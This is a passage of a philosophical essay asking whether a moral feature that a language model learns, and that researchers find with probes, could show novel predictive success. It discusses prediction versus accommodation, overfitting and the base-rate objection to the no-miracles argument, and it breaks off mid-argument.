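# What Would Count as Novel Predictive Success for a Learned Moral Concept

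## What is a learned moral concept, and what would it have to predict?

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. People write a lot about right and wrong, and a model trained on their writing learns to represent the difference, so its internal activity on a description of a theft differs from its activity on a description of a kindness. A moral feature is a pattern or direction in that activity that varies with how moral or immoral the text is. A learned moral concept is the feature together with the way the model uses it to classify, judge or act.

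Many philosophers of science think a theory deserves special credit when it correctly predicts something its makers did not build it to fit, because such a success is a reason to think the theory is at least roughly true. Whether a learned moral concept could earn this credit depends on how the model learns the concept and on what the concept would predict.

### From text to a moral feature

A model begins as a layered network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, start out random. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what emerges as learned features, which are patterns that the model picks up from the data and that nobody coded by hand. Researchers therefore have to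 look for them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, because even someone who can read every weight in the model must still posit the features and then find them.

Researchers usually look for a learned moral concept in a model's hidden state. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) explains that after each layer, a model has a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word, and that its answer comes from the vector at the last position. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number for how far the hidden state points in that direction.

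Take a small invented case. A researcher writes a few dozen sentences about everyday conduct. Half describe thefts (a man lifts a purse from a stranger's bag) and half describe kindnesses (a man carries a stranger's shopping up the stairs). The researcher labels the thefts "wrong" and the kindnesses "right", runs every sentence through the model and saves the hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those saved states to test what information is there. For a hidden state h it computes a score

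s = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the label is "right". Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The finished w is the direction that the researcher was after.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the theft sentence has the hidden state (−1, 1), the kindness sentence has (1, 0), and training produces w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The theft sentence then scores −3, which makes the probability of "right" about 5%. The kindness sentence scores 2, which makes it about 88%. Now the researcher tries a sentence unlike any in the probe's training set, about a company that keeps forty thousand hens in a shed too crowded for them to spread their wings. If its hidden state is (−0.5, 0.5), the score is −1.5 and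 the probability of "right" is about 18%, so the probe classes this example of factory farming as wrong, along with theft.

Actual probes work in much the same way, though the contrast between the sentences varies. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) paired each sentence with moral content with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic, so the probes separate moral from neutral sentences, not right from wrong. In the smallest model, each hidden state had 2,048 numbers, so a probe had 2,049 adjustable values but only 64 training sentences. This can lead to overfitting, where the probe fits accidental features of its training data and does worse on new data. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times and measured how close each retrained probe's direction was to the original.

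After pre-training, developers usually train a model further on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this stage and concluded that moral directions arise in pre-training and that the later training selectively alters them. So human judgment enters twice before any probe exists, through what people wrote and then through what they approved of, and a third time through the researcher's labels.

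A probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use. To test whether a model used its moral directions, Yu and colleagues added them to the hidden state while the model was running, and its moral answers shifted in predictable ways. This result doesn't establish what the directions represent. Liga and colleagues point out that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component inside the model could be responding to any of these, and in the 14 models they examined, largely the same components handled thefts, risky shortcuts and rude remarks.

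### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that every philosophy except realism turns the success of science into a miracle. The argument that grew out of this remark, in the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, is short. The best scientific theories predict what people observe with astounding accuracy. If those theories were far from the truth, their success would be a miracle, so it is better to conclude that they are approximately true. (Critics reply, among other things, that the argument ignores how rare true theories may be to begin with.)

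Some successes are unsurprising because the theory or model was built or selected to fit the data. This is called accommodation. Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* gives the example of a scientist who measures a quantity P twice, finding 3 when another quantity Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1. She draws a straight line through the two points and announces the law P = 7Q + 3. The law gets both measurements right because she used them to construct it. If she then measured P at Q = 5 and found 38, the law would have correctly predicted a result that she had not used to construct it.

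The standard example of a novel prediction, a correct result that the theory was not built or selected to produce, comes from optics. Augustin Fresnel's theory treated light as waves in an elastic medium. *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, by Worrall, recounts how Poisson worked out that, if the theory was right, the centre of the shadow of a small opaque disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Fresnel had not suspected this absurd-looking consequence, and most of his peers took it as a refutation. Then Arago performed the experiment and the white spot appeared. Worrall admits that the real history was less clear-cut, and he infers only that Fresnel's theory was approximately true, because later theories imply that it was strictly false. Philosophers disagree about what makes a result novel, but those who infer approximate truth from predictive success rely on cases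 like this one because the success cannot be explained by the theory having been adjusted to fit the result.

Machine learning researchers use the word "prediction" far more broadly, for any output a model gives. In that sense, the probe makes a prediction about the purse-snatcher even if that exact sentence was in its training set, and calling the output a prediction implies nothing about truth.

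Predictive success could be evidence for a claim about the model or for a claim about morality. When a probe works on new sentences, or when adding its direction to the hidden state changes the model's answers, researchers learn that the model contains a direction of a certain kind. They can check this repeatedly by running the model again. The more ambitious claim is that the feature sorts actions, at least approximately, by whether they really are right or wrong. A probe could pass every test of the claim about the model without providing evidence for or against the claim about morality.

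### Three things a feature might predict

Philosophers disagree about whether the ambitious claim is about anything. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what people think, although some philosophers use the name without the second condition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism*, 2005). Moral naturalism is the form of moral realism on which moral facts are natural facts, open to broadly scientific study (*Moral Naturalism*, 2006, in the same encyclopedia). Some who deny moral realism think "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. Others think it makes a claim that is never true. Still others think it is true only because people's attitudes make it true, in the way that they make a diamond worth $1,000 (*Moral Anti-Realism*, in the same encyclopedia).

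With that in hand, the probe's score of −1.5 for the hen shed has at least three possible readings.

It might be a prediction of people's present judgments, that most people shown the sentence today would call the company's conduct wrong. A survey can settle that within a week. Whoever runs the survey has to choose carefully whom to ask and how to word the question, but doesn't need a view about moral realism. Someone who thinks moral talk only expresses feelings can still accept the survey's result.

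It might instead be a prediction of people's future judgments. Perhaps most people today accept such sheds and most people in 2080 will not. This is still an opinion forecast, a prediction of what people will judge right or wrong. To check it, we have to wait, or else use a model trained only on old texts and compare its predictions with judgments people have made since. An opinion forecast can succeed for reasons unrelated to ethics. For example, cheap egg substitutes might make it easier for people to condemn the sheds, and a good forecaster would take that into account.

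The score might instead be a claim that keeping hens in this way is actually wrong, whatever anyone thinks now or later. Only this reading makes moral truth the conclusion of the no-miracles argument, and only a realist, or someone close to one, will grant that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. No survey can settle whether such a claim is true. People commonly suppose that their moral disapproval can be mistaken, however sincere, and that societies can get morally worse as well as better. If they are right, today's judgments and those of 2080 can both be wrong.

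A feature can satisfy any combination of the three readings. One that matched every present and future survey might still track only opinion, and a poor match with those surveys wouldn't show that a feature was wrong about the hens.

### The puzzle

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply the distinction between accommodation and prediction to trained models. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction if it did not. "Correct" here requires a ground truth, a standard fixed independently of the model. In their example, a network looks for cancer in images of lymph node tissue, and pathologists' annotations are the ground truth. They also argue that a correct output for an unseen input can still be an accommodation, because training selects for patterns, and a new image from the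 same hospital repeats the patterns of the old ones.

If the moral probe agrees with people about a fresh sentence on shoplifting, the agreement is plainly accommodation, because the sentence is one more instance of what the researcher's labels taught. Agreement about the hen shed would be new to the probe, whose training set had no animals in it, but it may not be new to the model. The probe reads a direction that was already in the model, and the model's training data came from across the internet, where people have argued about factory farming at length. The people who rated the model's outputs may also have rewarded some answers on the subject. Even if no trace of the topic had reached the model, agreement with a survey would still be a success at predicting human judgment, which the writing, the ratings and the labels all express.

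Suppose now that most people asked find the shed acceptable, but the probe's score is still −1.5. The most favorable explanation is that the feature tracks something the majority has missed. But the direction may respond to unpleasantness in general, since a crowded shed is unpleasant to read about; Reblitz-Richardson names emotional charge as a possibility that the controls in that study did not exclude. The probe may also have overfitted its few dozen sentences, or the training text may over-represent people who write against factory farming, so that the score reflects a vocal minority's opinion. Some of these explanations can be tested, for instance with sentences that are just as unpleasant but describe no wrongdoing. Ruling out all the alternatives would make the favorable explanation more interesting but would not confirm it. That would require finding out whether the shed is wrong,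 which is the question on which the probe's score and the majority's judgment differ.

In the hospital, when the network disagrees with a doctor who has glanced at the slide, a laboratory can stain the tissue for markers of cancer, and the result depends on neither of them. Fresnel's critics could test his theory by looking at the shadow. Survey responses are also independent of the model, so they are a good ground truth for a forecast of opinion. But if the majority can be mistaken, survey responses can't be the ground truth for what is actually right, and a moral discovery would show up in cases where the majority is mistaken.

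People face a similar difficulty. Early opponents of slavery also took their moral concepts from the society around them, and they had no set of known correct answers with which to prove the majority wrong. But they did have arguments, which others could examine step by step and accept or reject. The probe gives only a score of −1.5, so we need some other reason to trust it over what most people think. A record of novel predictive success is the obvious candidate, provided that someone can identify the successes without first settling the moral questions.

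## When does a correct result count as a novel prediction?

Philosophers of science have argued for half a century about what makes a success novel, and much of the argument concerns Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the sun shifts slightly from one orbit to the next. Nineteenth-century astronomers measured the shift and found it larger than Newton's theory implied. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure, which astronomers had known for decades.

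### Four criteria

Imre Lakatos at first counted a result as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. The bending of starlight meets this criterion. General relativity implies that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and nobody had measured the bending until two expeditions did so during the eclipse of 1919. But Syrjänen (2022) points out in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* that the criterion excludes the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about and which physicists regard as very strong evidence for relativity. Syrjänen also imagines a theorist whose theory implies a result that a colleague has already found but not yet published. It would be odd if the colleague's finding, which the theorist doesn't know about, weakened the support for her theory.

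Elie Zahar and Worrall instead proposed use-novelty, which counts a result as novel if the theorist did not use it to construct the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Zahar held that Mercury's orbit meets this standard because Einstein had not used it to construct general relativity. Douglas and Magnus (2013) report in *State of the field* that others dispute Zahar's history. The dispute exposes a weakness in the criterion, since applying it can require knowing what a theorist was thinking.

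Worrall later asked whether a theorist would *need* the result to construct the theory. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists work it out from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits, so those bands don't support the wave theory itself. They can then use the wavelength to predict what the same light will do in a different experiment, and success there supports the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives another of Worrall's examples. Seen from the earth, planets sometimes seem to reverse course. This follows directly from Copernicus's claim that the earth and the planets orbit the sun, because the earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy could produce the same motion only by adding circles, called epicycles,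 and adjusting them to fit. Everyone had known about the reversals for centuries, but on Worrall's view they support Copernicus far more than Ptolemy. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. A trained model has billions of weights adjusted to fit data, so it looks more like Ptolemy's system than Copernicus's, which is one reason to suspect that most of its outputs are accommodations.

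In 1974 Musgrave proposed that a result is novel for a theory if the best existing rival does not also imply it. Mercury's orbit is novel for general relativity in this sense because Newtonian mechanics got it wrong. Critics object that if two theories both imply a result and neither theorist used it, the older theory gets the credit merely for being older. Musgrave's test is still useful for moral features, where the obvious rival to "this feature tracks right and wrong" is "this feature tracks what most people write." If both imply the same verdict on the crowded hen shed, the verdict is not novel in Musgrave's sense, even if the researcher kept examples about hens out of the probe's training set.

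Roger White (2003) says that a theorist accommodates a piece of data if she designed her theory to entail it, and predicts it if the theory entails it without her having designed it to. He points out that why a theory entails something is a matter of logic and needs no explanation, but how the theorist came to choose a theory with that consequence does. She may have designed it that way, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are aimed at the target. The fit between theory and data is evidence of this reliability if she didn't design the theory to fit, but not if we know she did.

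### Overfitting, with numbers

Suppose one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, lists the results, which have no apparent pattern, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person names all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Patrick Maher, who devised the example, argued that we should trust the second person more about the last toss, because 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that the person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange replied with a coin that alternates between heads and tails. In that case we trust both people about equally, because we can see the pattern ourselves.

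Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober pointed out that we often can't see for ourselves whether a theorist has overfitted the data. In an invented example, a spring stretches by 2 cm for every kilogram hung on it, and a student measures the stretch with errors of about 1 cm. She fits two curves to her four measurements. One is the closest straight line, y = 0.6 + 1.6x. The other is a cubic, which has four adjustable numbers and so can pass through all four points exactly.

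| Weight (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Measured (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Cubic (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | not yet measured | 7.0 | −7 |

The cubic fits her data perfectly but implies that a fourth kilogram will make the spring 7 cm shorter than it was with no weight. It has fitted her measurement errors as well as the spring's behavior.

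The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit for the flexibility that produced it. For each type of curve, the score is

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable values. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the first term equals minus half the sum of the squared misses, plus a constant that is the same for every curve and can be ignored. The line misses by 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 cm. The squares add up to 3.2, so the line scores −1.6 − 2 = −3.6. The cubic misses nothing and scores 0 − 4 = −4, slightly worse. A flat line at 3 cm has only one adjustable value, but it misses every point by 2 cm and scores −9, so simplicity alone isn't enough.

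Hitchcock and Sober then compare two imaginary modelers. Annie Accommodator fits her curve to all the data. Penny Predictor fits hers to the first part and correctly predicts the rest. Syrjänen goes through the five situations they consider:

- If Penny and Annie arrive at the same curve, it makes no difference who predicted what.
- If we can see both curves and compute their scores, we should choose the better score and ignore the history.
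- If we can't see the curves but know that each woman fitted every point she had exactly, we should prefer Penny's, since she could not overfit data that she didn't have.
- If we know that both used Akaike's score, we should prefer Annie's, because she had more data to work with.
- If we don't know how either of them chose her curve, we should prefer Penny's, because her success is evidence that she avoided overfitting.

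The spring illustrates the last of these. Suppose Penny had only the first three measurements. A parabola drawn exactly through them gives a stretch of 13 cm at 3 kg, where the student measured 5 cm. A straight line fitted to the same points gives about 6.3 cm. So if Penny's prediction was roughly right, she probably hadn't drawn the parabola.

Researchers usually have to test a moral feature on sentences that its probe didn't learn from. Reblitz-Richardson's probes had far more adjustable values than training sentences, which left ample room to fit whatever labels they were given, and nobody can tell from a probe's weights whether they capture a moral distinction or an accident of wording. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) makes the general point that training data alone can't show whether a model will work on new data.

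### The case against prediction

On Hitchcock and Sober's account, prediction is valuable only as a sign that a theorist has avoided overfitting. Most philosophers who favor prediction now agree that its value is as a sign of something, but they disagree about what. One candidate is that the theorist has not fudged. Chemists once thought that burning substances released a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Anyone can see that this is a fudge without knowing when it was proposed. If we can always judge a theory's quality this directly, knowing its history adds nothing. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." Accommodating known data can also be entirely legitimate. In Deborah Mayo's example, someone calculates a class's average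 test score from the students' scores. She built her claim about the average entirely from the data, and she could hardly have better evidence for it.

Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists never have the perfect view of theories and evidence that would make prediction redundant. This seems right, especially for neural networks. But Syrjänen also objects that when many theorists compete over long periods, some false theories will succeed. If a hundred research groups each used a worthless probe to forecast five yes-or-no changes in public opinion, and each forecast had an even chance of being right, we should expect about three groups to get all five right, and those would be the groups we heard about. A successful record therefore means little until we know how many other attempts there were.

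Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation even has an advantage of its own. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a motive to fabricate or trim the data so that it comes true. A scientist who has yet to form a hypothesis can simply fit it to whatever she finds. Other things being equal, then, we should be more confident that accommodated data are accurate. The effect on the hypothesis H follows from a rule due to Richard Jeffrey for updating on uncertain data D:

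new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose, for illustration, that H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If we are 95% confident that accommodated data are accurate, the probability of H is 0.775. If we are 85% confident that predicted data are accurate, it is 0.725.

Dellsén accepts that prediction may have advantages too, and thinks that in most cases there is no obvious way to tell whether they outweigh those of accommodation. Fraud is also less of a worry when other researchers can easily check the data, as they can by rerunning a probe on a model whose weights are public. It remains a worry when a company reports that a private model predicted a shift in moral opinion, and the company also chose which forecasts to publish.

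### When a moral theory fits too well

Moral philosophers also fit theories to data. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes much of their work as building models. A moral model takes the plain facts of a case as input and gives a moral verdict as output. For example, the input might be that a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The data are cases paired with the verdicts philosophers already find intuitive. Powers assumes moral realism for simplicity, so the model's verdict counts as a prediction about a moral fact.

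Suppose a philosopher starts from the principle that we should always save the greater number. This implies that the bystander should divert the trolley, which seems right. Then a critic points out that it also implies a surgeon should kill a healthy patient and give the organs to five others, so she adds a clause against using a person as a means. In Frances Kamm's Tractor Cases, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and in one version it stops because the diverted trolley hits the one person. The new clause may forbid diverting the trolley here, although doing so seems permissible, so she adds another. After each repair, her theory agrees with every intuition collected so far, just as the cubic agreed with all four measurements, but she has no more reason than before to trust it on the next case. There will be more cases to test it on, since Powers found 25 trolley cases in the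 index of one of Kamm's books, many with variations.

Powers uses Kant as a historical example. Kant's rule that we must treat humanity always as an end, and never merely as a means, does not distinguish between men and women. Yet Kant also asserted that the husband is superior to the wife. Powers treats this assertion as an extra parameter that fits the theory to what Kant's contemporaries found unremarkable, though not as an account of how Kant reasoned. The parameter is ad hoc, and it leads to bad predictions elsewhere, since a theory that includes it implies that unequal pay and women's exclusion from public life are acceptable. Worse, it protects a faulty verdict, because without it the conflict between the rule and the customs of the day might have led someone to question the customs.

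Few of the usual scientific remedies carry over to ethics. Statisticians hold back part of their data for testing, but Powers doubts that ethicists know which verdicts to hold back or have enough good ones to spare. Simplicity can at best break ties. Agreement among theories doesn't help much either, because theories tend to agree about easy cases like promise-breaking, and we want to resolve the hard ones. Powers proposes that philosophers be most willing to revise a theory over cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates the original trolley case and the one in which you push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It doesn't obviously generate the Tractor Cases, so a philosopher whose theory gives an odd answer about them might reasonably keep the theory unchanged. Powers grants that someone looking for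 moral laws without exceptions can't set cases aside this way.

I find the diagnosis more convincing than the parallel with curve-fitting. There is no agreed way to count the parameters of a moral theory, so nothing corresponds to k. It is also not always clear which additions are ad hoc. The clause that protects the surgeon's patient was also added in response to a single verdict, and Powers does not object to accommodating that verdict. We recognize Kant's addition as a bad patch partly because we already reject its content.

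The larger difference is that the student's mistakes with the spring were random, whereas moral intuitions can be wrong in a consistent direction. More measurements would expose a curve fitted to random mistakes. But if her ruler had read 3 cm too high every time, a straight line would have predicted her further readings well, and all of those readings would have been wrong. Kant's contemporaries tended to err in the same direction about marriage, so a simple theory fitted to half of their verdicts could have passed a test on the other half while repeating their error. Powers notes that a weather forecaster who predicts clouds can check by looking at the sky, but sets aside the question of how anyone could check a moral model's predictions against the moral facts.

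### A scale of novelty for a moral feature

A moral feature has the same difficulty when the verdicts used to test it come from the same society as the text it was learned from. Novelty can rule out simpler explanations of success, such as memorized sentences or copied opinions, but it can't remove an error that the text and the verdicts share. Novelty also comes in degrees. Mario Alai, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, asks whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory, how improbable the result was beforehand, and how much it differs from the data that went into the theory. For a trained feature, these questions suggest a three-step scale.

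The lowest step is an unseen case of a familiar kind, such as the new sentence about shoplifting. A correct verdict on such a case is some evidence that the probe didn't just memorize its training sentences, but a program that looked for words like "stole" might do equally well.

The middle step tests the feature on a whole moral domain that researchers have kept out of training. For example, they could exclude the treatment of animals and then test the feature on the hen shed. Success would be hard to explain by word-matching and would suggest that something learned from how people treat each other extends to a different kind of victim.

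Animals are easy to keep out of the probe's training set but hard to keep out of web-scale pre-training text, because moral verdicts on them appear in recipes, restaurant reviews, novels and court reports as well as in essays about animal ethics. If a million documents bear on the subject and a filter catches 99.9% of them, a thousand remain. A stricter filter risks removing text the model needs to understand the question. The model still has to know what a hen is and how crowding affects it, but words like "cramped" and "humane" describe and judge at once. Someone arguing about slavery may also write that suffering matters no matter who suffers, which bears on hens without mentioning them. It isn't clear whether that sentence contaminates the test or is the kind of general lesson the test is supposed to detect.

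Even a perfect filter would not be enough, because human raters may later reward kindness to animals. The researcher may also try probes on thirty layers of the model and report the one that does best on animals. That probe's success is an accommodation, because the researcher used the animal results to choose it, even though it was not trained on any sentences about animals. Outsiders often can't check any of this, because developers rarely publish all of their training data.

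The highest step is an outcome that did not exist when the model was trained, such as the result of a later vote or survey, so the training text cannot have reported it. Syrjänen notes that even if timing has no importance in itself, novelty in time ensures that nobody can have used the result, because nobody knew it. The model's training must end before the outcome occurs, and the researchers must fix their forecast in advance.

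A late date isn't enough to put a result on this step, however. Next year's survey on shoplifting doesn't exist yet, but anyone can predict what it will find. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, describes a stranger who makes a long list of precise predictions about your future, all of which come true, and calls this a "glorious" success because the predictions were bold. The equivalent for a moral feature might be a published forecast that most people in a named country will condemn crowded hen sheds by 2040, made when polls and trends there point the other way. If it came true, it would be novel by the criteria of Lakatos, Zahar, Musgrave and White, although it would have predicted only people's opinion.

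## Does the no-miracles argument apply to trained models?

Suppose many bold forecasts based on a moral feature come true. Concluding from this record that the feature is accurate would require applying the no-miracles argument to a trained model. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works even for physics, and one objection to it is arithmetical.

### The base-rate objection

Let T stand for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory makes successful novel predictions", and write P(S | T) for the probability of S if T is true. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

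1. P(S | T) is high.
2. P(S | not T) is low.
3. Therefore, P(T | S) is high.

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson pointed out that the conclusion does not follow. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain why with a medical test. The test detects every infection but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people, and one person in a thousand is infected. A clinic that tests a thousand people should expect about 51 positive results, only one of them from an infected person, so a patient who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being infected. People usually answer 95% to questions like this, according to Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*. Those who do have ignored the base rate, which is how common the infection is among the people tested.

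Bayes's theorem puts the base rate, P(T), into the calculation:

P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)].

If true theories succeed 95% of the time, false ones succeed 5% of the time, and one theory in a thousand is true, then a successful theory still has less than a 2% chance of being true. A realist therefore needs a figure for P(T), the base rate of true theories, and Magnus and Callender doubt that one is available. If we could find out what share of our current theories are true, we would already have grounds for believing them and wouldn't need the argument. If we can't, the realist has to assume that the share is substantial, which an anti-realist won't grant. A clinic can estimate how many of its patients are infected because infected patients eventually develop symptoms, but true theories show no comparable sign and "merely continue to be true".

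Stathis Psillos replied that we can sometimes ignore base rates. In one of his cases, which Dyck examines, a witness says that the cab in a nighttime hit-and-run was blue. In her city 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, and she identifies colors correctly 80% of the time, so the probability that the cab was blue is only about 41%. Psillos suggests that a witness who knows how rare blue cabs are will say "blue" only when she is sure, so we should believe her. Scientists who expect most theories to be false would be similarly cautious. Dyck answers that this caution only lowers P(S | not T), the probability that a false theory succeeds. Even if it fell to 0.01 and true theories always succeeded, a base rate of one in a thousand would leave a successful theory with about a 9% chance of being true.

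### Estimating the base rate from the success rate

In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair, which Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends. Instead of starting with one successful theory, they consider all the theories that scientists in a field have tested and count how many succeeded. Every success comes from a theory that is approximately true or from one that isn't, so

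P(S) = P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) (1 − P(T)).

Rearranging gives the base rate:

P(T) = [P(S) − P(S | not T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not T)].

The count gives an estimate of P(S), and anyone who accepts the two premises has already accepted rough values for the other probabilities, so the realist no longer has to assume a base rate.

Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel extended the argument to AI in 2024. They illustrate the repair with numbers that apply equally to theories and models. In their example, accurate models succeed with probability 0.9, inaccurate ones succeed with probability 0.1, and 30% of all models succeed. The base rate of accurate models is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful model is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. Out of 1,000 models, 225 of the 250 accurate ones succeed, as do 75 of the 750 inaccurate ones.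 So 225 of the 300 successful models are accurate, even though most models fail.

This result depends heavily on the 0.1. In a variation invented for this report, not taken from Rowbottom and his colleagues, the test is easy to pass without tracking anything moral, perhaps because every wrong act in it is also unpleasant to read about. Inaccurate models now pass with probability 0.25 instead of 0.1. If 30% of all models still pass, the base rate falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.077, and the probability that a successful model is accurate falls to about 0.23. The table extends the variation to other pass rates.

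| Pass rate of inaccurate models | Accurate models per 1,000 | Chance that a successful model is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 294 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 250 | 75% |
| 0.15 | 200 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 143 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 77 | 23% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, inaccurate models alone would produce all the observed successes. According to Dyck, Dawid and Hartmann proved that a successful theory is more likely true than not if the overall success rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories. An overall rate of 0.3 meets this condition if false theories succeed at a rate of 0.1, but not if they succeed at a rate of 0.25.

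The counting is also difficult. Magnus and Callender think it is impossible to draw a fair sample of all the theories scientists have considered. A sample of the theories scientists now accept would be biased, since they chose those theories partly for their success. Dyck adds that scientists discard the clearly hopeless theories before testing, so the false ones that remain probably succeed more often than false theories in general. Florian Boge asks why we should treat the record of old theories as evidence about a new one. We wouldn't expect a new weather forecaster in ancient Greece to do well just because some other forecasters had. Nyström argues that Boge's challenges do not make the repaired argument invalid, and notes that anyone who thinks there is too little data can wait for scientists to test more theories.

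Some of the counting is easier with moral features, because a research group can log every probe it trains and publish the failures along with the successes. It would still have to decide which probes to count, such as those on every layer of one model or those on many models. It would also need to estimate how often inaccurate features pass, for example by running the same moral test on features that track something else, such as unpleasantness or sentence length. If a quarter of those passed, the invented variation would be close to reality.

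### From theories to trained models

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel consider three reasons why the argument might not carry over from theories to AI systems. One is that a neural network doesn't store sentences, so it seems to contain nothing that could be approximately true. They answer that truth is one kind of accurate representation, and that a map can represent a river accurately without being a sentence. They therefore replace approximate truth with accuracy in their version of the argument.

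Some philosophers also think that nothing represents anything unless somebody intends it to. Rowbottom and his colleagues reply that the leading naturalistic theories of how brain states come to be about things do not require such intentions and could cover trained networks too.

Scientists rarely predict anything from a theory alone. When Urbain Le Verrier worked out where astronomers should look for Neptune, he relied on Newton's laws, estimates of mass, an idealized model of the solar system, and a supposed law about the spacing of planets that is far from true. His success counts in favor of the whole apparatus. A network can be treated as an apparatus of this kind, which addresses the remaining worry that nobody can point to a theory inside one.

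Rowbottom and his colleagues' main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a competition against other systems, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), while the runner-up's was 2.8. Such accuracy would be very surprising if the system misrepresented how proteins fold. They claim only that this argument is as good as the original no-miracles argument, and they concede that an anti-realist might use the AI version to discredit both.

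Training weeds out whatever fails, but this doesn't explain why a particular trained model succeeds. Jarrett Leplin made the same point about scientific theories by comparing them to Wimbledon finalists. The tough qualifying rounds explain why the finalists are great players, but not what makes any particular finalist great.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) later settled for a weaker conclusion in *Explaining AI's successes*. They now infer that a successful model contains quasi-representations, which would count as representations if they were also *about* something. Their example is GraphCast, a global weather forecasting system. Some pattern inside it might correspond to the structure of a storm and help produce the right forecast, whether or not the pattern is about the storm in the way a meteorologist's thought is. This weaker conclusion is easier to support, and they think even an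 anti-realist could accept it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to a trained network and then to a researcher's explanation of it. Like a theory, the network condenses data and predicts new cases, so its success suggests that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world. Similarly, if the explanation correctly predicts the network's activity at every layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have nothing to do with how the network works. They also require that the activity represent something, and they take three tests for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and a researcher must be able to make the network misjudge an input by altering the activity.

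The second use is the safer one for a moral feature, since it supports only a claim about the model. The first is more doubtful. To show that the activity carries information about wrongness, a researcher needs examples that are known to be wrong, and in practice that means examples that people have labeled wrong. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the argument might also explain why large models come to have similar internal structures, though Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models doesn't settle what they represent.)

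### Do models make novel predictions at all?

Pizzochero and Ratti say that trained models hardly ever make successful novel predictions, whereas everyone discussed in the previous section assumes that they do.

Pizzochero and Ratti's criterion for distinguishing prediction from accommodation uses Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Dennett calls a pattern in data real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits, but if the picture shows five evenly spaced bars, a shorter description will do. Training does something similar when it finds compact rules that connect inputs to outputs, so Pizzochero and Ratti hold that it selects for patterns. On their criterion, a correct output is an accommodation to the extent that the input contains patterns the model was selected on, and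 a prediction to the extent that it does not.

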